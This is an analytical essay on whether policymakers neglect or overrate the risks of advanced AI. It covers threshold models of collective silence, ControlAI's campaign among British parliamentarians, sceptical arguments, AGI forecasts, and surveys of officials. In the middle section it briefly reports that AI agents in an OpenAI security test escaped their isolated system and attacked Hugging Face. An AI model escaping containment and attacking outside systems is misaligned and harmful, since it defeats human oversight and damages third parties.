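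Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She pointed out that people often ignore real fire alarms, and doubted that alarms work mainly by removing embarrassment. Fear of looking foolish may not fully explain the experiment, since a neighbour's calm may also be real evidence that nothing is wrong. Groups often act on unclear dangers without an alarm, as evidence builds up and people discuss it. If she is right, the lack of a single decisive event matters less than whether people are willing to ask each other what they think.

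The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued in 2020 that milestones in AI, such as the self-driving car, would provide warning, and he compared them to canaries in a coal mine. Self-driving cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but their arrival didn't settle any questions about AGI. A milestone provides evidence, but people can't use it to coordinate if they never agreed beforehand what it would mean.

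People can also create something like an alarm on purpose. When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, it said that one aim was to create common knowledge of how many experts were concerned. García Martínez later used the list of signatories in her briefings. She found that parliamentarians asked her for proof when she only asserted the risk, but became curious about why the people building AI were worried when she used the list. But politicians learned from the statement only what scientists and executives thought, so they still had to guess what other politicians thought.

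### Ten legislators

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter assumed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. His main example was a riot, but the model also applies to speaking publicly about an awkward subject.

The table shows two hypothetical groups of ten legislators, A to J, and how many others must speak about extinction before each legislator will.

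| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Second group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

In the first group, A speaks without prompting. Everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers, so A remains the only one. In the second group, B needs only one speaker, so she follows A. C needs two and speaks next, then D, who needs three, and so on until all ten have spoken.

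The groups differ by one point in one person's threshold, and their average thresholds are 4.6 and 4.5. A journalist who heard only the legislators' public statements would conclude that the first group dismissed the risk and the second was alarmed by it. Both conclusions could be wrong, because a legislator's threshold for speaking doesn't show how worried they are. J, for example, may be the most worried legislator but also have the most to lose by speaking.

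Most persuasion in the model also has no visible effect. In the first group, if a campaigner lowered J's threshold from 9 to 3, still only A would speak. Lowering B's or C's from 2 to 1 would lead all ten to speak. A campaigner can't see the thresholds, which is a reason to approach everyone in the group.

Real legislators care more about who has spoken than about how many have, and colleagues' ridicule of the first speaker could raise everyone else's threshold for speaking. The threshold model is also too easy to fit after the event, because researchers can always choose thresholds that reproduce what happened. To test it, they need evidence about thresholds that doesn't come from the outcome itself.

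### The word "extinction" in Parliament

In late 2024 ControlAI began asking British parliamentarians to support a short public statement. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of leading AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It says that specialised AI brings benefits but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

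García Martínez first showed the statement to several staffers and MPs, who all told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, by the originator of ControlAI's strategy, reports that many policy specialists had similarly warned that the subject lay outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas politicians can voice without seeming extreme.

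They were wrong. By mid-May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians she had briefed had signed. A year later nearly half had, according to a review on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, and the statement had 125 supporters. There were 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

García Martínez describes support growing in three stages. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because they had no colleagues' names to reassure them and felt they were taking a risk. Steady briefing then brought the total to between 40 and 50. After that, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and each new signature took less work. This pattern roughly fits Granovetter's model.

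Her count of briefings strengthens the case. She held about 70 in roughly the six months to mid-May 2025 and about 70 more in the nine months to February 2026, so more frequent briefings don't explain the faster growth in signatures. But she wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", and the later totals don't show that for signatures. The table's total for May 2025 is a third of 70 briefings, which leaves out anyone who signed without a briefing.

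| Date | Supporters | New supporters a month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0 | |
| Mid-May 2025 | about 24 | about 4 |
| Early December 2025 | just over 100 | about 11 |
| Early May 2026 | 125 | about 5 |

Growth more than doubled and then halved. The campaign may have run out of people with low thresholds, or ControlAI may have shifted its effort, since by then it was also pressing for a ban on superintelligence. The silence did not collapse the way it does in the second group of ten. By May 2026, about 46 MPs had signed, or 7% of the House of Commons.

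The review by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. It puts the People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on membership of the European Union, at 87 a year, all of them MPs, whereas ControlAI gained only about 35 MPs a year. The reviewers disclose that some ControlAI staff founded the group they belong to and that ControlAI commented on their draft. They also concede that they don't know how many signatories would have reached the same view without a briefing.

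### Other explanations for the signatures

Selection explains part of the one-in-three figure, since García Martínez met only people willing to meet her. Supporters who later made introductions presumably sent her to colleagues likely to be sympathetic. The rising success rate might therefore reflect friendlier audiences or a better pitch, rather than reassurance from seeing other names. But the staffers predicted that nobody would sign, and signatures from even a biased sample refute that.

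Some parliamentarians may have signed out of politeness. García Martínez says that they rarely tell a visitor that a meeting has wasted their time, which is why she counts signatures instead of compliments. But a signature can also be a courtesy, especially when it takes little effort, and ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* invites parliamentarians to join by sending "a quick email". The statement is also easier to accept than the word "extinction" suggests, because signatories acknowledge that experts have given the warning without having to agree with their estimate of the risk. A Labour MP who signed was also asking for a law that her party's manifesto had promised.

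To test how much the signatures meant, a sceptical commenter on the *Spectre* post counted 35 MPs among the supporters in early 2026 and searched for what five of them had said about AI. The search found only one, Ben Lake, speaking about superintelligence. The other four had said nothing about AI or had talked about subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. The commenter also found that 33 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion about the dangers of chatbots, so a few dozen names may be easy to collect for any complaint about AI. Five MPs is a tiny sample, but the figures in lgonza's review are similar. It counts 20 public statements on extinction risk that resulted from the briefings, at most one for every six signatories.

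Others did things that politeness can't easily explain. In March 2026, eleven MPs sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Des Browne (2026), a former defence secretary who had signed the statement, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that every government could in principle agree to prohibit superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), dozens of MPs and peers also backed Alex Sobel's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. A Labour member risks more by backing a ban that the government opposes than by repeating a manifesto promise.

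Outside events also raised interest in AI. García Martínez herself mentions the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's head, Miotti, credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with waking up lawmakers around the world. The resignation can't explain the first 125 signatures, which came before the summer of 2026, but it may explain some of the support for the September bill.

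A more basic problem is that most of these parliamentarians had no hidden worry to reveal. The *Spectre* post says most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction before their briefings. The campaign is good evidence that politicians will sign an alarming statement once somebody explains it, and fair evidence that they sign more readily after colleagues have done so. The only evidence of pluralistic ignorance is the staffers' and MPs' mistaken prediction about everyone else, and even that is incomplete, because nobody recorded whether those who made the prediction would have signed themselves.

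### Open secrets

Silence about AI may have been more deliberate among the people whose job was to inform politicians. The sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, in *The Elephant in the Room* (2006), uses "conspiracy of silence" for a group that jointly avoids mentioning something they all know about. This can happen without anyone organising it, as long as some people don't tell and others don't ask. Zerubavel argues that the silence gets harder to break as more people join in and time passes, partly because whoever speaks up must explain why they said nothing before. Members usually also avoid discussing their silence.

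The *Spectre* post similarly claims that many staff at AI policy organisations believed in the risk of extinction but talked to politicians about "current issues", because they thought that raising extinction would make them look less respectable. If so, many legislators were unaware of the risk partly because better-informed people had assumed they would not listen. Each organisation's silence would also have made the subject look more extreme to the others.

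This is a campaigner's charge against rival organisations, and the post offers no internal documents to support it. The sceptical commenter replied that an organisation might have thought it more useful to ask for better testing, or more money for the AI Security Institute, than for a global ban. A group that makes that choice openly isn't in a conspiracy of silence, though a group probably is if its staff tell each other that AI might kill everyone but tell ministers only about deepfakes.

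### Groupthink in pandemic planning

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry identified a closely related fault in the British government's pandemic planning. Its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (July 2024), found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had concentrated on influenza, and their 2011 strategy was outdated and too inflexible for the virus that arrived in 2020. Ministers did not hear a wide enough range of scientific opinion and did not sufficiently challenge what they heard. Advisers lacked the freedom to express dissenting views, and the report concluded that "groupthink" had often undermined their advice.

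In groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made popular in the 1970s, the wish for agreement stops a close group from examining its plans, and its members may sincerely come to share one opinion. This differs from pluralistic ignorance, where members privately disagree with the opinion they all appear to share. The two look the same from outside because nobody objects in either case. Groupthink better fits the Inquiry's evidence about the scientists who really expected influenza, while pluralistic ignorance better fits any adviser who had doubts but didn't voice them.

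The inquiry's criticism of how advisers worked doesn't depend on hindsight, because a committee that discourages dissent is badly run whatever happens next. Hindsight does make it easy to fault officials for planning for the wrong pandemic, though influenza was a reasonable thing to fear. The finding about dissent is relevant to AI because it concerns planning for civil emergencies, the same work that produces the National Risk Register. It makes it plausible that officials who do this work could leave a doubt about AI unspoken, but it isn't evidence that they have.

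Hallett recommended "red teams", groups of outsiders whose job is to challenge the official plan. They would help with either fault. Someone who is assigned to object doesn't need to know whether anyone agrees with her, and once she has spoken, a colleague who needed one other person to speak first can join in.

### What a private survey could show

Researchers could look for pluralistic ignorance about AI by asking legislators in confidence whether they think the risk of extinction calls for new laws, and what share of their colleagues they think would say yes. Suppose 40 of 100 MPs said yes, but the average guess was that only 15 would. That would be strong evidence of hidden concern, since only 7% of MPs have signed ControlAI's statement. If 10 said yes and the average guess was also 10, the silence would reflect what MPs believe.

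In *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2019), political scientists Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley surveyed members of the public and of political and intellectual elites, and found that all groups underestimated how many other people held pro-climate views. In an experiment, correcting people's estimates increased their own support for climate policies.

None of the polls of legislators described earlier measured both what legislators believed about AI and what they thought their colleagues believed. Teneo's came closest. Most MPs in that poll thought a safety or security argument against AI would best persuade their colleagues. This counts slightly against pluralistic ignorance, because MPs who thought their colleagues were indifferent to safety would have chosen a different argument. But "safety or security" covers fraud and cyberattacks as well as extinction, and the poll did not measure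 what the MPs themselves believed.

The smoke experiment raised the possibility that legislators have already stopped worrying because other people are silent. Even a good survey would miss this, but an experiment could detect it. ControlAI could email the MPs who have not signed, tell a randomly chosen half how many of their colleagues have, and compare how many in each half then sign. If knowing the number makes no difference, the campaign's faster growth in 2025 had some other cause.

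## The objection that policymakers overrate AI

A confidential survey might find that most legislators are unworried about AI for good reasons. Many critics of the AI industry think policymakers already take its claims too seriously. If they are right, an official who leaves AGI out of her plans is using sound judgement, and those who accuse her of neglect have believed the industry's marketing.

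The critics argue that most AI researchers doubt current methods will produce AGI, and that the people who say it is close are raising money to build it. They expect useful AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because organisations take decades to rearrange their work around a new technology. They also argue that talk of AGI distracts politicians from questions that voters could settle now, such as who should control AI and where nobody should use it.

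In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) applies this argument to national security. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He worries more that governments will stumble into long wars because they expect too much of military AI, and that a collapse of the investment boom will cause a financial crisis.

Lindsay's estimate is for a single system that exceeds human abilities in every area. An AI system could help attackers shut down a power grid without coming close to that. Lindsay also argues that writers on AGI contradict themselves, for instance by describing AI as a source of both order and chaos. Nuclear weapons have arguably been both, so this isn't much of a contradiction.

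### What researchers said about AGI

In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) accuses policymakers of believing the industry's hype. His main evidence is a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

That question was about a method, and a researcher who believes that larger models and more computing power won't be enough could still expect someone to find the missing idea within five years. Doubt about scaling also doesn't imply that AI is safe. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell criticised the "vast investments in scaling". But he has long warned about losing control of AI, and he co-chaired the safety chapter of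 the report that contains the survey. That chapter, in AAAI (2025), sets out the argument that machines more capable than people would probably pursue the wrong goals, and that people could not stop them.

The survey's sample also limits what it can show. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body, so a result on one topic may come from far fewer than 475 people. Academics have a smaller financial stake in AGI than company researchers, which is a reason to listen to them. But about a quarter of respondents did not call success by scaling unlikely. That share isn't a probability, but when the stakes are high, it is reason enough for policymakers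 not to dismiss the possibility.

Salvaggio is more convincing about definitions. He shows how the meaning of AGI changes during Ezra Klein's conversation with Ben Buchanan. It starts as a system that does anything a person can do at a computer, becomes the less demanding "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and later becomes more demanding again. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested that AGI is any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. A minister who is told that AGI will or won't arrive by 2028 should therefore ask what the speaker means by it.

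### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

Heads of AI companies have a poor record of predicting when advanced AI will arrive. In April 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human around the end of 2025. Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* reports that Sam Altman claimed AGI could arrive in 2025. Neither forecast came true by any demanding definition.

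Similar optimism has led governments to fund AI before. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, hoping for new military abilities and fearing that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute says the programme failed even by its own standards, and points out that it too relied on increasing computing power and data.

Other forecasters have underestimated how fast AI is progressing. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's views on AGI, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Another of its 2026 reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, said recent test results suggested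 that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | April 2024 | Smarter than any human around the end of 2025 |
| Jon Lindsay | November 2025 | Almost no chance of AGI by 2041 |
| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, on the same condition |
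| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | July 2026 | October 2032 for the "first general AI system" |

The 2050 date assumes that most of the panel's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% only some years later. This is approximate, because it combines medians from two questions. Still, a 40% chance of AGI within the careers of today's junior officials hardly justifies ignoring the subject.

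These forecasts are easy to misreport. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, noticed that the institute had presented some answers as the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, when it had asked which scenario would match reality best. The institute agreed to correct this.

The experts could be underestimating AI's test scores and still be about right on AGI. A model can improve quickly at mathematics and programming without outperforming the best tenth of lawyers, managers and diplomats. But if AI keeps exceeding the panel's forecasts, 2050 is more likely to be too late an estimate for AGI than too early.

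### Are the warnings marketing?

The AI Now Institute argues that claims about AGI serve the companies making them, because as long as AGI seems close, investors keep paying for data centres and governments treat the companies' success as a national goal. It calls the US government, under both Biden and Trump, the industry's "chief enabler".

*The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (2026), an Indian Express opinion piece by an AI policy researcher at IIT Bombay, extends this charge to warnings of disaster. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their isolated system and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The writer accepts that this happened but objects to words such as "agents" and "messages" because he thinks they make statistical programs seem human and therefore more valuable. He calls the choice between immense wealth and existential threat "a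 cynical misdirection".

Companies probably do gain from seeming powerful, but that doesn't settle whether their claims are true. The warning also began long before anyone had an AI product to sell. As AAAI notes, Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines "to take control". The safety chapter questions whether companies even benefit from the idea that their technology will end humanity.

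The writer's complaint about vocabulary is fair, but Hugging Face had to contain a breach whatever people called the programs. He still wants governments to regulate AI as they do other technologies.

Some people make a narrower charge without denying the danger. *AGI Hype*, a forum post, argues that industry benefits from policies focused on AGI. A reader replied by asking how someone who thinks AGI is imminent and deadly can get policymakers to take seriously the conclusion that development should stop. An official who hears only that AGI is imminent may decide to build it faster, in which case the warning has made her overrate AI's promise without making her more careful.

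*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a May 2026 reply to the best-known sceptical essay, makes a similar accusation against the sceptics, suggesting that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true. That may be true, but it is no better an argument than dismissing the warnings as marketing.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is by Narayanan and Kapoor, the two Princeton researchers who objected to using speculative probabilities of AGI risk. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They offer "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat AI.

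In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model. Companies build products with it, such as a code editor. Early users try them, and eventually people and organisations change how they work, which may require new laws. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in capabilities doesn't necessarily make people and organisations change how they work any sooner.

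In September 2025 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gave some evidence for this. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. According to the newsletter, adoption feels faster than it is because new abilities now reach everybody at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they usually decide not to.

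Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from predictions for the years to 2026 that an opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, published in 2021. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence soon. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

Their theory doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, so impressive new models don't refute it. This makes it more robust than most sceptical positions but also harder to test. However, they also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and researchers can check both predictions. There is already some evidence against the second. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found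 that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests, so this doesn't refute the prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to this. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. An independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), had less impressive results. It gave agents questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting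 papers. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly supports low forecasts of economic growth much better than it supports ignoring danger. A criminal can use a new AI tool the same day, while a hospital may need years to approve one. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the argument for jobs but doubts it for risks. Replying in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agreed that jobs and risks need different arguments, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

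The Hugging Face attack is also a difficulty for the claim, in the newsletter's summary of the theory, that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The agents harmed an outside organisation during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the test system was badly designed, and that better security would have stopped the agents without any scientific breakthrough. If so, somebody has to make sure that companies have that security.

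Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to act, so an official who cites their essay as a reason to do nothing has misread it. They oppose "extraordinary" measures, meaning those that restrict activity before any harm has occurred, burden companies that haven't caused the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. Instead they recommend heavy investment in resilience, which spreads defences across society so that safety doesn't depend on controlling a few AI models. They blame the lack of such investment partly on "sclerosis" in the US federal government, and warn that without that investment governments may have to take harsher and less effective measures later.

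### "Not actually intelligent"

In 2023 Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, advised policymakers that AI "is not actually intelligent". It was responding to governments whose plans assumed that AI was intelligent. Some of its advice has held up better than the rest.

| Chatham House in 2023 | The record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI imitates narrow parts of human intelligence in narrow tasks | Aged badly for work on a computer |
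| Driverless vehicles aren't in use at scale, and crewless robots are mostly experimental | Aged badly |
| Language models make highly unpredictable errors | Still true |
| Many firms have seen no substantial gains from AI | Still largely true |
| More capable systems may make ethical problems worse | Looks stronger |

Chatham House gave a passable high-school essay as its example of success for language models. In September 2026, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The best score in July 2025, on an earlier version of the problems, was about 5%. AI Now Institute objects that such tests contain only clear questions with definite answers. That is a reason not to infer that Astra can run a ministry, but solving these problems is still much harder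 than writing a school essay.

Work without definite answers is harder to assess. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the code for others to check. They still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

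Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, and autonomous weapons have arrived "in force", according to AAAI's safety chapter. But Chatham House was right about unpredictable errors. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

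Chatham House said that breakthroughs might be "right around the corner" or a long way off, so it didn't forecast that AI would stall. The larger problem is its advice to weigh AI's failures more heavily than its successes when judging whether the technology is ready. This makes sense for a department buying software to assess benefit claims, where each error may hurt someone, but not for judging threats. A program that breaks into a computer system in only three of ten attempts would be too unreliable for most jobs. But if each attempt is independent, a criminal who runs it ten times has about a 97% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

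### Treating AGI as inevitable

Müller and Spielkamp, of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously but think that the idea of AGI has too much influence on policy. They argue, as others have, that distant dangers distract from present harms. They also object on democratic grounds that officials who assume superintelligence is coming ask how to align it with human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it or who should decide.

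They add that estimates of extinction risk seem neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but that these estimates draw attention away from values that can't be quantified, such as dignity. They also think analysts tend to focus on dangers with short, simple causal chains. For example, human rights abuses could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against any large threat, but few models of existential risk include this.

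Their evidence for AGI's influence includes the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety research. The Indian Express article puts total investment in data centres and language models at a trillion dollars, about $3,000 for every dollar of those grants. The grants may still have displaced money for work on accountability, but only if the foundation would otherwise have funded that work.

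AGI has been discussed in Washington. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports on a forum that the federation held in the US Capitol in September 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares attending an AGI conference as a sceptic to going to a service of someone else's faith. A forum can give policymakers a one-sided picture, but their attendance doesn't show that they believed it.

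Research on language gives some support to the point about inevitability. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) analysed 31 texts on AI, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. It found that the texts often described AI as acting by itself, which hid the people making decisions about it, and described the future in ways that left little room for democratic choice. The writers were prominent technology commentators, including developers, investors and journalists, rather than politicians, so the study shows the language that politicians are likely to hear but not how many repeat it.

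Chatham House has more direct evidence from governments. It quotes one national AI strategy that forecast "a transformational impact on the whole economy", and another that proposed requiring AI in other public investments. It also says that some governments assumed as a matter of policy that machine intelligence would keep growing until it matched or exceeded human intelligence. These strategies date from 2023 or earlier, when the evidence for such confidence was much weaker.

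People can believe that AGI is possible without seeing it as inevitable. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal argue that because companies are openly trying to build AGI, citizens should decide whether democracies ought to allow the attempt. The MPs who want to ban superintelligence also treat building it as a choice. Müller and Spielkamp's criticism applies much more to a government that promises to win the race to AGI than to one considering whether to stop it.

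### Overrating growth and underrating danger

A government can overrate AI's benefits and neglect its dangers at the same time. The Trump administration, counting partly on AI investment, expected much faster growth in 2026 than the IMF later forecast, while the president called warnings of an AI takeover a hoax. Critics of New Zealand's AI strategy say that it relies on higher productivity but includes no plan for displaced workers. A defence ministry could trust AI to guide its weapons before the technology is reliable, and still underestimate how much it helps hackers.

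These errors can come from judging good and bad news by different standards. Chatham House noticed that AI strategies gave the same weight to undemonstrated benefits as to harms that had already occurred.

A simple check of a government's consistency is to ask which AI systems it assumes in each of its plans. If its treasury expects AI to transform public services by 2035, it is counting on systems much more capable than today's. To be consistent, the government should assume those same systems, rather than the chatbots of 2023, when it plans for unemployment, fraud and loss of control. It may still conclude that the dangers are small, perhaps because it expects safety techniques to improve as well.

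### What each side would have to concede

People who think policymakers overrate AI would have to give up the claim that it only imitates narrow skills and stop citing the AAAI survey as a forecast of when AGI will arrive. They would also need a separate reason for ignoring attackers and accidents during tests, because slow adoption by businesses doesn't protect against either. They could still reasonably distrust companies' timetables and expect modest economic growth from AI.

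Critics who accuse policymakers of neglect have to concede that several confident predictions of AGI have failed, and that some governments have believed too many of the industry's promises. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, so an official who also expects it around then isn't neglectful for doubting an earlier date. Critics would need to show that she has failed to prepare for something that is likely even on her timeline, such as AI-assisted hacking.

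Both sides think that self-improving AI would matter a great deal, but they disagree about how close it is and how far it could go. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their public leaderboard of AI agents into an early warning system that shows when agents cross important thresholds. If their opponents agreed on the thresholds in advance, a government could use the results to decide when to change its plans.

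## Whether visible warnings end the neglect

A government that waits for clearer signs of danger assumes that it will notice them and act in time. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked whether that assumption would hold: "Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?" He was asking whether they would manage it without the special efforts that people such as Yudkowsky were calling for.

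### The argument for hope

Muehlhauser set out an optimistic argument that he did not endorse. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. It has four premises:

1. The signs will be visible. AI mostly improves gradually, and new ideas often take years of small adjustments before they work well.
2. Elites will notice. Information is increasingly easy to get, and tests that compare AI with people influence what everyone thinks of it.
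3. Elites will take safety measures. Governments already search for dangerous asteroids and spend heavily on climate change, and leaders would want to prevent an AI disaster for their own sake.
4. The measures will be enough. Leaders can find the best experts by simple rules, such as looking for Nobel laureates, and early AI systems can help to make later ones safe.

The argument works only if all four premises hold. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be about 41% (0.8⁴). Things could also turn out well if a premise failed, for instance because advanced AI proved easy to control, but elites would deserve little credit for that.

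Muehlhauser's answer was "probably not". He put the chance of AI arriving without visible signals above 10%. He also thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their safety measures would probably fall short. His examples of failure were the 2008 financial crisis, the Iraq War and climate change. Climate change is an example on both sides of his argument, since governments have spent a great deal on it without solving it.

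He then gathered others' opinions in *Elites and AI*. The cryptographer Wei Dai thought mainstream elites might make a "last-minute scramble" to slow AI down, probably too late. The economist James Miller feared that countries would race to build superhuman AI even if they understood that haste could destroy the world. Miller argued that companies might do the same because investors can ignore outcomes in which no one survives to lose money. Robin Hanson, another economist, called Miller's assumptions extreme but did not explain why.

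The optimists included Anna Salamon of MIRI, who argued that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, so people have good reason to solve the problem together. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out that countries had used only two of the more than 10,000 nuclear weapons they had built. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected that before each hard control problem, people would face a slightly easier one with slightly smaller consequences for failure. Salamon and Miller could both be right, because rivals who all want a safe outcome may still be tempted to outpace each other.

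Muehlhauser warned that these quotations were not representative of any particular group. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) describes how the institute sought better evidence by asking Sinick to study how policymakers had handled comparable events, and promised in advance to publish the whole correspondence. The initial findings were inconclusive. Sinick judged the risk from geomagnetic storms far too small to compare with AGI, and the eradication of smallpox only somewhat similar. He had looked only briefly at cyberwarfare, the Cuban missile crisis and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

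### Why governments did not seem to mind

In *Why don't governments seem to mind* (December 2021), Gooen asked why companies could openly try to build AGI without governments objecting. He wrote that a company announcing a private nuclear arsenal would attract attention, but AGI had met with "crickets". He assumed that governments saw the companies' claims as overconfident marketing.

One reader replied that governments were just as relaxed about companies' plans to colonise Mars or replace national currencies. Another objected that governments do respond to what these companies already do, such as launching rockets or selling cryptocurrency to investors, and ignore only their grand ambitions. If so, governments were silent in 2021 because they tend to regulate things that exist, a sensible habit but less so when a technology might cause serious harm soon after it first appears.

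In a post he described as quickly written and uncertain, Gooen guessed that official inattention could end quickly, particularly in the United States, and events soon supported this guess.

### Awareness, agenda and binding action

Officials can be aware of a danger without putting it on the agenda, and can put it on the agenda without taking binding action. They are aware of a danger if they can describe it accurately. It is on the agenda if a body with the power to decide discusses it at a summit, in a hearing or while negotiating a bill. Action is binding if it applies to AI companies without their consent and penalizes them for not complying.

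The danger here is a catastrophe from advanced AI, including loss of control. Laws on deepfakes or electricity bills don't count as action against it, though they can show how quickly a legislature can act.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measure of how a visible event changed officials' opinions. It reports two surveys of randomly chosen elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships. The first had 524 respondents in spring 2022, and the second had 504 in spring 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

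| | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% | +20 |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% | −15 |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is far larger than the six points or so, in either direction, that chance could produce in samples of this size. A shift in party balance can't explain it either, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans (59%, up from 55%). Support rose more among Republicans than among Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant.

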